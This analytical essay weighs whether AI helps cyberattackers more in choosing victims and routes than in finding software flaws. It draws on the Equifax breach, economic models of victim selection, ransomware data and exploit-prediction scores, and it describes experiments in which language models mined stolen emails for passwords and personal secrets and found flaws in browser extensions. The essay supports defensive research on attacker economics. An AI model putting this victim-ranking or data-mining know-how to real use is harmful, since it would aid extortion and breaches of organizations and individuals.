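# Whether AI helps attackers more in choosing targets than in finding flaws

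## Finding flaws and choosing targets as two parts of an attack

A cyberattack is an unauthorized attempt to break into, spy on, steal from or disrupt a computer system. Many attacks start from a mistake in software that lets an outsider do things only an administrator should be able to. Security researchers, software companies and attackers have searched for such mistakes for decades, and AI models have recently become very good at finding them.

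Finding a software flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker also has to decide which known flaw is worth exploiting (only a small share of published flaws are ever exploited), which organization to use it against, and where to go once inside. AI can help with these decisions as well as with finding flaws. Which kind of help adds more to attacks affects what defenders should fix first and what people who test AI models for dangerous abilities should measure.

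### The stages of an attack

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a chain of stages, meaning that a failure at any stage stops the attack. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the defense company Lockheed Martin, published the best-known version in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They adapted it from American military doctrine on targeting, which runs from finding a target to assessing the damage.

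1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker researches possible targets and selects among them.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker joins an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that turns a flaw into unauthorized access or control, to a program that will give remote control of the victim's machine.
3. **Delivery.** The attacker gets the package to the victim. In the cases Lockheed Martin's own response team saw between 2004 and 2010, this mostly meant email attachments, websites and USB drives.
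4. **Exploitation.** The attacker's code runs, usually by way of a software flaw, though tricking a person also works.
5. **Installation.** The attacker leaves something behind that preserves access.
6. **Command and control.** The compromised machine connects to a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now issue commands.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker copies data out, alters or destroys it, or uses the machine as a stepping stone to others.

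The 2017 breach of Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, shows how the stages look in practice. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, reconstructs it from Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials. (GAO did not check the company's security controls for itself, so this is largely Equifax's version.)

On March 7, 2017, the Apache Software Foundation announced a flaw in Struts, a popular kit for building web applications, and released a fix the same day. A US government team issued a public warning on March 8. The reconnaissance came on March 10, when somebody scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the server behind the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. Weaponization seems to have taken little effort, since the intruders already had software, from an unknown source, built to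 exploit the flaw. They reached the server over the internet, exploited the flaw, and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data.

The theft began on May 13. GAO describes it as a separate incident, so the thieves may not have been the people who scanned in March. They stayed hidden on the network and sent commands through encrypted connections the website already had, which made the traffic look ordinary. After searching other databases for sensitive data, they found a store of personal records along with unencrypted usernames and passwords. With these credentials, they got from the 3 databases that served the dispute website into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data, and removed that data in small pieces. This went on for about 76 days. GAO reports that at least 145.5 million people were affected; the House Oversight Committee's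 *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the number at 148 million, nearly half the US population.

In 2020 a federal grand jury in Atlanta indicted four members of the Chinese military for the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* sets out the charges, which no court has tested. The defendants allegedly spent several weeks working out how Equifax had organized its databases and looking for personal information in them. By contrast, the flaw that let the attackers in was already public, and an exploit for it already existed.

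This breach shows that an attack on this scale can happen without anyone discovering a new software flaw. A single breach can't establish that finding flaws is the easy part of an attack, and this one is a convenient example because its flaw was already public.

Hutchins and colleagues had made a related point from the defender's side, complaining that security vendors fixated on previously unknown exploits when "the exploit is but one change in a broader process". In their worked example, an attacker tries the same organization three times in seven months. On the first try, the attacker uses a new exploit against which the defenders have no protection, but the attempt fails because they recognize the packaging and block the delivery. On the second try, the attacker keeps the exploit but changes the packaging and delivery, which gets past those two defenses, but another defense still holds.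 A new flaw helps this attacker, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the operation.

### Flaws, misconfigurations and the lists that record them

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines "vulnerability" to include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. Separating these kinds of weakness helps in assessing what AI adds.

From here on, *flaw* means only a mistake in software or its design that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A *misconfiguration* is a weakness in how somebody set a system up, such as giving an account more permissions than it needs. Equifax had both. The Struts mistake was a flaw, and the misconfiguration was an expired digital certificate on a device that inspected network traffic for signs of intruders. Because the certificate had expired, the device let encrypted traffic through without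 inspecting it. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee says it had lapsed for 19 months. When an administrator replaced it at the end of July, signs of the intrusion became visible. No software company could have issued a fix for the expired certificate, and a tool that reads source code for mistakes would not have found it.

When a flaw becomes public, it normally gets an entry in the *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. The Struts flaw is CVE-2017-5638. A *known flaw*, or *n-day*, is already public, usually with a fix that many organizations have not installed. A *zero-day* is a flaw that somebody exploits before the product's maker has published a fix.

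The difference affected how people judged Equifax. Early claims attributed the breach to another Struts flaw, CVE-2017-9805, which became public only on September 4, 2017, weeks after the theft had ended. If that had been right, the thieves would have used a zero-day, and Equifax could hardly have protected itself by updating its software. On September 13 the company confirmed that the intruders had used the March flaw, and the Apache Software Foundation blamed Equifax for not installing the update. Equifax had received the government's warning but sent it to an out-of-date mailing list that left out the staff responsible for the fix. A week later, the company's own scan failed to find the flaw on the dispute website, although the intruders had found it with a scan days before.

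Attackers never use most catalogued flaws. When they do use one, specialists say it has been exploited *in the wild*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck each keep a *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list* of such flaws.

### Choosing a flaw, a victim and a route

"Choosing targets" runs together three decisions that an attacker makes at different moments and with different information.

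*Flaw choice* is deciding which flaw to use, and *victim choice* is deciding whom to attack. The two can come in either order. GAO notes that some scanning programs sweep internet addresses to see who is running a vulnerable version of a program; an attacker who works that way chooses the flaw first and then looks for victims who have it. A spy ordered to read one ministry's email starts with the victim and needs a flaw that works against it. *Path choice* is deciding which route to take inside a network, and it often means combining several weaknesses that would each achieve little alone. The Equifax attackers got in through a website for consumer complaints, found a file of passwords, and used them to reach dozens of unrelated databases.

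In the seven-stage chain, choosing a victim is part of reconnaissance, and so is much of the work of choosing which flaw to use. Choosing a path comes near the end, among the actions on objectives. Finding new flaws has no stage of its own. It happens before weaponization and is often done by someone who will never carry out an attack. Attackers who use a known flaw skip it.

These decisions leave different traces, so no single kind of evidence can settle the whole question. Flaw choice is the easiest to observe, because researchers can compare catalogues of the flaws attackers could have used with KEV lists, which show many of the ones they did use. Path choice leaves traces in the victim's records. Equifax could retrace the thieves' queries because enough of its logs survived, even though, according to the indictment, the defendants wiped log files daily. Victim choice is much harder to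 see from outside, because a breached company's logs don't show which other companies the attackers looked at and passed over. Researchers who study it therefore rely more on economic reasoning and field studies.

A result about one of these decisions is also weak evidence about the other two. An AI model might be very good at predicting which flaws attackers will exploit next month but still fail to navigate an unfamiliar network.

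### What "helps more" could mean

Suppose AI does make attackers better off. There are at least four ways in which that could show up: more attacks, a higher rate of success, greater harm from each success, or victims whom nobody bothered to attack before. The total harm is a simple product,

total harm = number of attempts × success rate × harm per success.

A gang that makes 1,000 attempts a year, succeeds in 2% of them and does $100,000 of damage each time causes $2 million of damage a year (the figures are invented). If AI doubles any one of those three numbers without changing the others, the total rises to $4 million. But different kinds of help change different numbers. A new flaw that no one can yet patch should mostly raise the success rate, especially against careful victims. Better victim choice might leave the success rate unchanged and raise the damage per success, because the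 gang now goes after organizations with more to lose. Better path choice could raise both. A change in the kind of victim may not show up in the total. If the gang moves from large firms to small clinics because AI has made the clinics worth its time, the total might even fall while a new group of people gets hurt.

So two researchers can disagree about whether discovery or choice matters more simply because one is counting attacks and the other is counting damage.

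Making one stage of an attack easier may change very little if a different stage, the *bottleneck*, limits how many attacks an intruder can carry out. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 5 to obtain an exploit and 60 to find a way through the network. An AI that supplies the exploit instantly would cut the total to 95 hours, letting the intruder carry out about 5% more attacks. An AI that only halves the time spent inside the network would cut the total to 70 hours, allowing 43% more. If the exploit took 60 hours and the network took 5, the AI that supplies the exploit would help more.

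*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, defines a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of the total resources for an attack. Security experts at Google estimated those resources for thirteen historical attacks, including the one on Equifax. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in major data breaches than in other kinds of attack.

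The experts were estimating the effort for a median cyber specialist at Google, working without AI. That is a sensible way to get comparable figures, but it describes someone who can do every stage given enough time. Plenty of would-be attackers can't. For a person who is unable to build or obtain a working exploit at all, that stage is a wall, and its share of an expert's hours says nothing about how much it would help to remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues have terms that capture the difference: *capability uplift*, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and *throughput uplift*, where it lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. (*Uplift* in general is what an attacker can achieve with AI over and above what the same attacker can achieve without it.)

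### Why the answer depends on the attacker

A criminal who attacks in bulk doesn't much care who the victims are. If one company has fixed a known flaw, the criminal can attack another that hasn't, so a known flaw that many companies have yet to fix is enough. This fits GAO's general description of cybercrime, in which "off-the-shelf tools are usually enough" and attackers tend to use custom-built ones only when a target's defenses justify the cost. Such a criminal doesn't need a new flaw and might gain more from a cheaper way to sort possible victims, unless scanning already finds more victims than the criminal can handle.

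For an extortionist who attacks one organization at a time, the payoff depends on finding a victim who can pay and can't tolerate disruption, and then on reaching the systems the victim can't do without. Choosing the victim and the path to those systems therefore seems to be most of the attacker's work.

A state intelligence service often cannot substitute one victim for another. If the ministry it wants to spy on has installed every fix, the service needs a zero-day, a misconfiguration or a gullible employee, so AI's help in finding flaws should matter most in such cases. But the Equifax indictment alleges that a state attacker got in through a known flaw and then spent weeks working its way through the network to the data.

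The type of attack also matters. In the initial analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, the bottlenecks for phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) are gathering information about the target, preparing the malicious payload and delivering it. Finding a new software flaw isn't among them. For zero-day attacks, finding a new flaw is the first bottleneck listed, followed by writing a reliable exploit, striking before a fix appears, keeping the flaw secret and selecting targets where the flaw will have the greatest effect. So choosing targets can be a constraint even for attackers who already have a new flaw.

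### The main positions

One view is that AI removes the barrier of finding new flaws, which could take a rare expert months. On this view, many more attackers will be able to reach well-defended victims once a model can find flaws easily. Another view is that AI makes analysis and choice easier, since attackers already had more flaws than they could use and lacked the time to work out which flaw, victim and route would be profitable. A more skeptical view is that attackers already had enough usable flaws and easy victims, so AI changes little until it eases whatever does limit them.

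The evidence on these views comes from economic models and field studies of how attackers pick victims, systems that predict which flaws attackers will exploit, and controlled tests in which AI models rank flaws, exploit them or move through simulated networks. It also includes counts of the flaws that attackers have exploited, reports of attackers caught using AI, and experts' estimates of where AI saves the most effort.

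## Economic models and field studies of how attackers choose victims

Researchers were studying how attackers choose victims long before AI could help with the choice. They started with the puzzle that most people neglect basic precautions online, yet most of them come to no visible harm in any given year. If attackers exploited every opening, far more people would be harmed.

Florêncio and Herley, both at Microsoft, offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who goes after millions of people at once needs the campaign as a whole to make money. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, to use their example, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. So attackers may have no profitable way to reach many of the people who would be worth robbing. Security advice tends to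 treat defense as only as strong as its weakest link, which may be right when an attacker has singled out one person.

In a 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley divided attacks by cost. *Scalable* attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach. *Targeted* attacks take effort for each victim, so they reach far fewer people, and the attacker has to choose victims worth much more than average to make up the difference. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them.

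A scalable attacker can also try to personalize, which pays if

extra cost per person < extra success rate × average value of a success.

*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of reading-group slides on Herley's paper, gives figures for this tradeoff. Personalizing an attack may multiply its success rate by 4.5, but the extra cost has to stay below $0.00002, apparently per person, which is too little to pay for any human research.

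### The cost of a wrong choice

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out what choosing badly costs an attacker. Suppose a fraction *d* of the population is *viable*, meaning that an attack on them would pay. Each attack costs *C*, and a viable victim brings a net gain of *G*. Attacking everybody makes money only if

d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred is a viable target, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Otherwise the attacker has to select targets, and may attack people who yield nothing or pass over people who would have paid. Wealth alone is a poor guide. The richest people are easy to identify, but stealing their banking passwords wastes a thief's time if the thief can't move the money irreversibly.

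In Herley's model the attacker gives each person a score based on whatever is visible, such as where they live or work, and attacks everyone above some threshold. A "90% score" is one that ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The attacker should loosen the threshold until the share of viable people it adds, divided by the share of non-viable people it adds, falls to

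(1 − d)/d × C/G.

This ratio rises quickly as victims become rare, and a high ratio means a strict threshold. With a 90% score and a gain of nine times the cost, the most profitable strategy reaches 81.8% of viable people when they make up 10% of the population, but only 34% when they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in possible victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims almost 24-fold.

Better selection can recover much of this. Suppose victims are so rare that attacking even the most promising 1% of the population would lose money overall. An attacker with a 90% score can then profitably attack only about 5% of the viable people, compared with about 21% for a 95% score and 59% for a 99% score. This seemingly modest improvement in sorting multiplies the number of victims by eleven, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect AI to matter through the choice of victims.

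Herley doubted that attackers could get such good scores. Building a 99% score might take hundreds of examples of viable victims, and an attacker who needs the score because victims are rare won't have that many. A language model might partly avoid this problem, since it can read a company's website and accounts without having seen hundreds of earlier victims, but it would still need feedback on who pays. Overconfidence also hurts attackers in Herley's model. If an attacker overestimates the density of victims tenfold and the gain fivefold, and mistakes a 90% score for a 99% one, they earn about one seven-thousandth of what they expected.

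The same reasoning explains why scammers say they are from Nigeria. The first scam email takes almost no effort to send, but each reply starts a long, laborious correspondence. A ridiculous story drives away people who would have backed out later, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. In one catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% another West African country. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian ones because the format is easy to copy, and mostly fail. I don't think the objection affects the mathematics of Herley's model, but it does mean that the scam only illustrates the model and doesn't test it.

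### Why attackers keep using old flaws

Choosing a flaw has its own economics. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the observation that web attackers use about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases (the same observation that lies behind attempts to predict which flaws attackers will use). Their explanation is that a new exploit has a large upfront cost, while running an old one costs next to nothing. The old exploit earns less as owners install fixes, but the attacker puts off building a new one as long as

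C / (r × N) > δ / (λ + δ) × Δθ.

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue per machine, *N* the number of machines and Δθ the extra share of them that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. If two flaws affect the same version of the same program, an exploit for the second reaches no additional machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker has no reason to build it.

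To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records extracted in 2013 from more than a million computers running Symantec security software, covering up to three years of attacks. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the later one used the same flaw as the earlier one. It usually did, and a new flaw became more likely than the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still relied on the same exploits. Attackers also favored flaws that were easy to exploit.

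The main exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, although the model implies that one should have been enough. The second exploit was largely a rearranged copy of the first, so it took almost no work to make. Allodi and colleagues count this in favor of their model, which allows for an "all-powerful" attacker, willing to use any flaw, if the cost of exploits falls to zero. Some people expect AI to create roughly those conditions, but one pair of browser flaws is weak evidence of how attackers would behave under them.

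The data are also limited to mass attacks on one company's customers more than a decade ago, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. Attackers might also reuse old exploits because few people can write new ones. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, since many sellers compete in underground markets. Allodi (2018) had infiltrated a prominent Russian market to observe the trade directly. Under either explanation, cheaper exploits should lead attackers to use more flaws, but it is less clear that they would earn more, because a second way into the same machines brings no new victims.

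### When a new flaw is worth more than a better choice

If an attacker can handle 100 intrusions a month and picks at random from 10,000 exposed systems, 2% of which are lucrative, the attacker will get an average of 2 lucrative victims a month.

Now suppose an AI model finds a flaw that exposes another 10,000 systems of the same kind. There are now 400 lucrative victims to be had instead of 200, but the attacker still handles 100 intrusions, and 2% of those are still lucrative. The yield stays at 2. Suppose instead that the AI ranks the original systems well enough that 10% of attempts hit a lucrative one. The yield rises to 10, a fivefold gain. (An AI that did most of the work of each intrusion, so that the attacker could handle 500 a month, would achieve the same gain with no ranking.)

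This result assumes that the newly exposed systems are of the same kind as the old ones. If the new flaw were in software that mainly rich companies run, so that 10% of the newly exposed systems were lucrative, the attacker could switch to that group and get the fivefold gain from the flaw alone. The result also depends on the attacker being short of time. If owners had patched all but 50 of the systems, the attacker would have time to spare and would need a new flaw to get more targets.

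A spy who has to get into one hardened ministry, however, gains more from AI that finds flaws than from AI that chooses targets. The spy has no list of victims to rank, and a new flaw that works half the time raises the chance of success from zero to 50%.

Whether AI helps more in choosing targets than in finding flaws depends on whether each type of attacker is short of openings or short of time, and on how much the possible victims differ in value. Field studies can help establish both.

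### What Dutch police records show

Most of the field evidence concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022) reviewed 453 reports that the Dutch police received between January 2019 and July 2022. They kept 353 after removing attacks on individuals, failed attempts and a few cases without ransomware.

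| Ransomware | Attacks | Victims' median yearly revenue | Average ransom demanded | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | 19 | €30.7 million | €6.6 million | 16.7% |
| LockBit | 16 | €4.6 million | €99,000 | 20% |
| Dharma | 14 | €4.0 million | €19,000 | 50% |
| Sodinokibi | 32 | €3.6 million | €658,000 | 18.5% |
| Phobos | 32 | €1.1 million | €21,000 | 30% |
| eCh0raix | 10 | €0.6 million | €750 | 20% |

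The median revenue of Conti's victims was about fifty times that of eCh0raix's victims, but this doesn't show that either group picked its victims by revenue. The criminals behind eCh0raix attack only network storage devices and leave every victim a note demanding the same amount. Their victims may be small because small firms are the ones that leave such devices exposed.

Overall, 21% of victims paid, and Meurs and colleagues found no clear difference by revenue or sector. Backups mattered much more. Only 6% of victims who could fully restore their data paid, compared with 28% of those with no backups and 48% of those whose backups proved unrecoverable after the attack. A criminal can look up a company's revenue in advance but can't easily learn the state of its backups from outside, and an intruder who reaches the backups may be able to ruin them. If these figures reflect cause and effect,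 an attacker improves the odds of being paid more by finding a way to reach the backups than by picking a richer company, though the richer company may still face a larger demand.

These figures come only from victims who went to the police. More than half of the ransom amounts were missing, and the researchers estimated them statistically for their regressions.

To account for unreported attacks, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, combined police reports with the records of a large incident response company and with the sites where gangs publish data from victims who refuse to pay. The less these lists overlap, the more victims are probably missing from all of them. For 2019 to 2022, they estimate 138 attacks on Dutch companies with more than 250 employees, a yearly risk of 1.3%, and 219 on companies with 51 to 250, a yearly risk of 0.6%.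 They estimate about 2,700 attacks on small companies but call that number unreliable, and conclude only that small companies suffered more attacks in total than the others.

it-daily's *Opportunity makes a thief* reports that researchers at the security company Sophos found that most ransomware attackers use whatever entry points are available, and that most documented victims are firms with limited resources. But small firms vastly outnumber large ones, so most victims would probably be small even if attackers preferred large firms. The rate per firm is more informative, and in the Netherlands it rises with size. That rise doesn't prove that attackers deliberately choose large firms, since a large company also has more machines and employees through which an attacker might get in.

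### What the Conti leak shows

Outsiders can see Conti's choices better than those of any other gang. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of the gang's internal chats. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about cybercrime, describes an organization with five-day work weeks, staggered shifts and two paydays a month. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

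Some of those employees worked on choosing victims. One ten-person team's duties included "operational and revenue reports on potential targets", according to an analysis by the intelligence firm Intel 471 relayed by The Cyber Post. According to the security company Varonis, Conti's researchers could search for organizations vulnerable to a particular exploit and pass them to the people who would use it. The researchers also seem to have gathered financial details to judge how much a victim could pay. Check Point Research describes a separate team that took over once someone had gained initial access to a network.

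Krebs on Security reports that Conti concentrated on companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. In Dutch police data, however, half of the Conti victims had revenues of €30.7 million or less. Nineteen victims in one country can't refute a claim about the whole gang, but they suggest that Conti often settled for smaller companies than it wanted.

One likely reason is that the people who set the strategy didn't always choose the victims. According to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of Conti's chats and payments, salaried operators in such businesses usually build and maintain the ransomware, while affiliates find and break into victims for a commission. An affiliate with access to a €20 million company has little reason to pass it up. Conti also talked to *access brokers*, criminals who break into networks and sell the access to others. A gang that buys from a broker can choose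 only among the companies the broker managed to get into.

Ransomware gangs therefore seem to select victims in two stages. Exposure determines which companies they can reach easily, and they then choose which of those to put the most effort into and how large a ransom to demand. The relative importance of exposure and choice varies between gangs and over time. *The Commercialization of Ransomware* (2026), which covers 525 strains from 2013 to 2025, traces a move from indiscriminate attacks to "big game hunting" and then to what it calls a ransom bazaar. Risk also affects whom gangs choose. According to Computer Weekly's report on Meurs's research with the Dutch police, gangs that carry on after a police operation typically go after fewer and less prominent victims, though some may just have lost the means to do more.

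### Whether AI makes small victims worth the effort

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will change which victims are worth attacking. Criminals have so far had to choose between breadth and depth: they can treat millions of victims identically or study a few closely. The paper uses a simple formula for the value of an attack:

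value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

An AI model could lower attackers' costs enough to make obscure programs with only a few thousand users worth attacking. It could also raise the profit per victim by reading what is on each machine and working out what that person would pay to protect.

Most of the experiments tested using a model to read each victim's data. The researchers used half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, as a stand-in for stolen files. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The gap was wider in some other languages, where the conventional tool missed nearly everything. A model also worked out that one employee was having an affair with a coworker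 by reading all his correspondence, which no keyword search could have done.

To test obscure software, the researchers gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them, and they confirmed 19, three of them severe. It couldn't finish proving that the flaws were exploitable, so people did that by hand.

The costs were still too high for many of these attacks. The conventional tool processed the Enron emails for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or $0.00012 to $0.0002 per email. That is six to ten times the $0.00002 budgeted in the 2010 slides for personalizing a mass attack. Finding the affair required a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection. But prices were already falling fast. One small model in the study cost less than a hundredth as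 much as the original GPT-4 and was better at spotting passwords.

In the paper, Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws in popular software, which is no longer a safe assumption. The argument about cheap reading depends much less on that assumption, and falling prices strengthen it. The experiments didn't measure whether anybody would pay. Finding a secret in an email archive is only one step toward extortion, and the *profit per victim* in the formula remains a guess.

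The Dutch figures allow a rough check. Conti's average demand was about 1.5% of its victims' average revenue. For eCh0raix, which used a fixed ransom note and did no research on its victims, the figure was about 0.06%. If attackers could research eCh0raix's victims and tailor demands to them as Conti did, and the same 1.5% held, the average demand would rise from €750 to about €19,000. Those assumptions are very uncertain, the samples are tiny, and the figures measure demands rather than payments. Still, it seems that tailored attacks on small firms could earn more than uniform ones.

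Cheaper tailoring could also make choosing victims less important. Under Herley's condition for attacking everybody, if a success brings $5,000 and each attack costs $100 of somebody's time, attacking everyone pays only when at least about 2% of people are viable victims. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the attacker could profit even if almost every attack failed.

### The argument that criminals already have enough

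The security vendor Root Evidence takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality* responds to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic said had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Root Evidence argues that criminals who want money already have "more targets than they can process" and enough working exploits, so new flaws will make them somewhat faster without changing what they do.

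The article divides an attack into nine steps and rates AI's effect on each as low or medium. It rates finding targets low because criminals already scan the whole internet automatically. It rates exploitation medium because AI can shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use. Moving through the network is also medium, since AI may find a route faster but the intruder still needs working credentials. The article rates both locating valuable data and turning access into money low because criminals know where to look and have established ways of getting paid. In this view, better ranking of targets is a real but incremental gain.

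Root Evidence gives no data for these ratings, but some of the field evidence fits them. Allodi and colleagues found attackers reusing old exploits for years. *Exploits Were Never the Point*, from the practitioner newsletter arunninghacker, reports that 35% of the operations it examined succeeded without any software exploit. Researching victims was also cheap for Conti even without AI. Its team of ten, at $2,000 each, cost $20,000 a month, while Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, or $15 million a month. Automating the whole team would have saved about 0.13% of revenue, not counting the commissions its members earned on ransoms.

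However, the low rating for ranking doesn't follow from the premise. If criminals have more targets than they can process, they are like the attacker with 100 intrusions a month, who gains nothing from new flaws but can gain a lot from better ranking. Root Evidence could reply that criminals already rank well enough, and that may be right for revenue, which is easy to look up. But about four in five Dutch victims didn't pay, so ranking could improve a great deal if attackers could tell in advance who would. Criminals can't easily see the best predictor in the police data, the state of the victim's backups, before breaking in.

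This suggests that AI may help extortionists mostly after they have broken in, as Carlini and colleagues expect and Root Evidence mostly doesn't. Meurs and colleagues found that victims were more likely to pay when attackers had stolen data, but that most gangs who claim to have stolen data haven't. Searching a victim's files for damaging ones used to take more labor than a small victim was worth. Conti could afford that labor for a company with €30 million in revenue, but a gang demanding €750 could not. If AI does the reading, small firms should be the first to face larger demands or more gangs that steal data.

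Neither argument covers spies. Root Evidence considers only criminals after money. Carlini and colleagues exclude states because states already have the resources they need and because the models of early 2025 were unlikely to find flaws that a state's own experts couldn't. The second reason has weakened as models have improved.

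## What exploit-prediction scores show about which flaws attackers use

If attackers keep using old exploits because new ones are expensive, outsiders should be able to predict many of the flaws they will use next month. Defenders have a strong reason to try, since they can't fix every flaw. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies that found a median repair rate of only 15.5% of open flaws per month.

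Deciding which flaws to fix first is called *patch triage*, and companies have usually done it by severity. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much harm that would do, but it doesn't estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it. Researchers have been trying to estimate that likelihood since at least 2010, when, according to *A Survey on Data-driven Software Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization* (2021), Bozorgi and colleagues first predicted exploits from public descriptions of flaws. The best-known result is the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), which a group of volunteers runs under FIRST, an international association of security teams.

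### How EPSS works

EPSS gives each flaw on the CVE list a probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues describe how version 3 calculated these probabilities.

The model learns from a record of past attacks. Security organizations log attempts to exploit particular flaws, using sensors on customers' networks and decoy machines set up only to attract attackers. Four organizations supplied 6.4 million observations from July 2016 to December 2022, each recording that attackers tried to exploit a given flaw on a given day. An attempt counts even if it failed or the targeted machine didn't have the flaw.

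The group then gathers 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw. They include its age, the company that made the software, phrases from its description, its CVSS ratings, how often people mention it on Twitter, and whether anybody has published exploit code for it. The model uses a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to find which combinations of this information tend to precede exploitation. Published exploit code affected the scores more than any other category of information.

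The model updates each flaw's probability every day using the latest information. In an example from *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), a flaw published on December 19, 2025 had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week later and 63.8% after 30 days. CISA added it to its KEV list on March 11, 2026.

The first version of EPSS predicted exploitation over the following year. Users found this impractical because they plan their repairs about a month at a time, so later versions predict it over 30 days.

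### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Suppose a company follows a rule such as "fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or above". Three fractions describe how well the rule works:

coverage = exploited flaws the rule selects / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws the rule selects / all flaws it selects

effort = all flaws the rule selects / all published flaws.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, which now develops the model, calculates this for about 239,000 flaws with CVSS scores. The severity rule selects 50.7% of them, or about 121,000. Attackers tried to exploit only 6% of those, or roughly 7,300, in the following 30 days. Those 7,300 are 74.6% of all the flaws attackers tried to exploit, so the rule misses about 2,500.

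A cutoff on the EPSS score can achieve about the same coverage by selecting only 6% of flaws, or around 14,000. Efficiency rises to 47%, meaning attackers tried to exploit nearly half of the selected flaws within a month.

A company that selected 50.7% of flaws at random would cover about 50.7% of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule does only 1.5 times as well as chance. The EPSS rule does about 12 times as well as chance. Severity is therefore a weak predictor of which flaws attackers will use, and the information that goes into EPSS is a much better one.

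### What the latest version's score measures

Daily scores began in 2021 with version 1, which used 16 inputs and could run in a spreadsheet. Version 2 (2022) used machine learning with more than 1,000 inputs, and version 3 (2023) added more sources of attack data. Version 4 (2025) also counted exploitation by malware and attacks detected on individual computers. Version 5 came out on June 15, 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws.

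Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 4, 2026, against 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.025. The company doesn't name the measure, but its description fits the one Jacobs and colleagues used, the area under the precision-recall curve. If you go down the list from the highest-scored flaw and note the efficiency at each exploited one, the measure is roughly the average of those efficiencies. In a random order, efficiency stays close to the share of all flaws that attackers exploit, which would explain the 0.025.

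A model scores well on this measure by ranking exploited flaws near the top. Ranking the many flaws that nobody uses near the bottom adds little to the score, and even a poor model can do it. The score depends only on the order of the flaws, so a model could score well with probabilities that are all far too high. Jacobs and colleagues checked the probabilities separately and found that version 3's closely matched what happened. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same data. Version 3 scored 0.780 on data from December 2022, but that doesn't show that it's better than version 5, because both the flaws and the record of attacks have changed since.

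The measure also counts each exploited flaw equally, whether attackers tried it on one network or thousands, and whether they have used it for years or started yesterday.

### A small share of flaws attracts widespread attacks

*A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, shows that few exploited flaws are attacked widely. Attackers had tried to exploit about 6% of 237,687 published flaws. Attacks on half of those reached no more than one in 5,000 organizations, and attacks on fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. Multiplying the two shares gives under 0.3% of published flaws, or about 700, that had been attacked that widely. The data cover more than 100,000 organizations, according to *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* by Tenable, a security company that sponsored the study.

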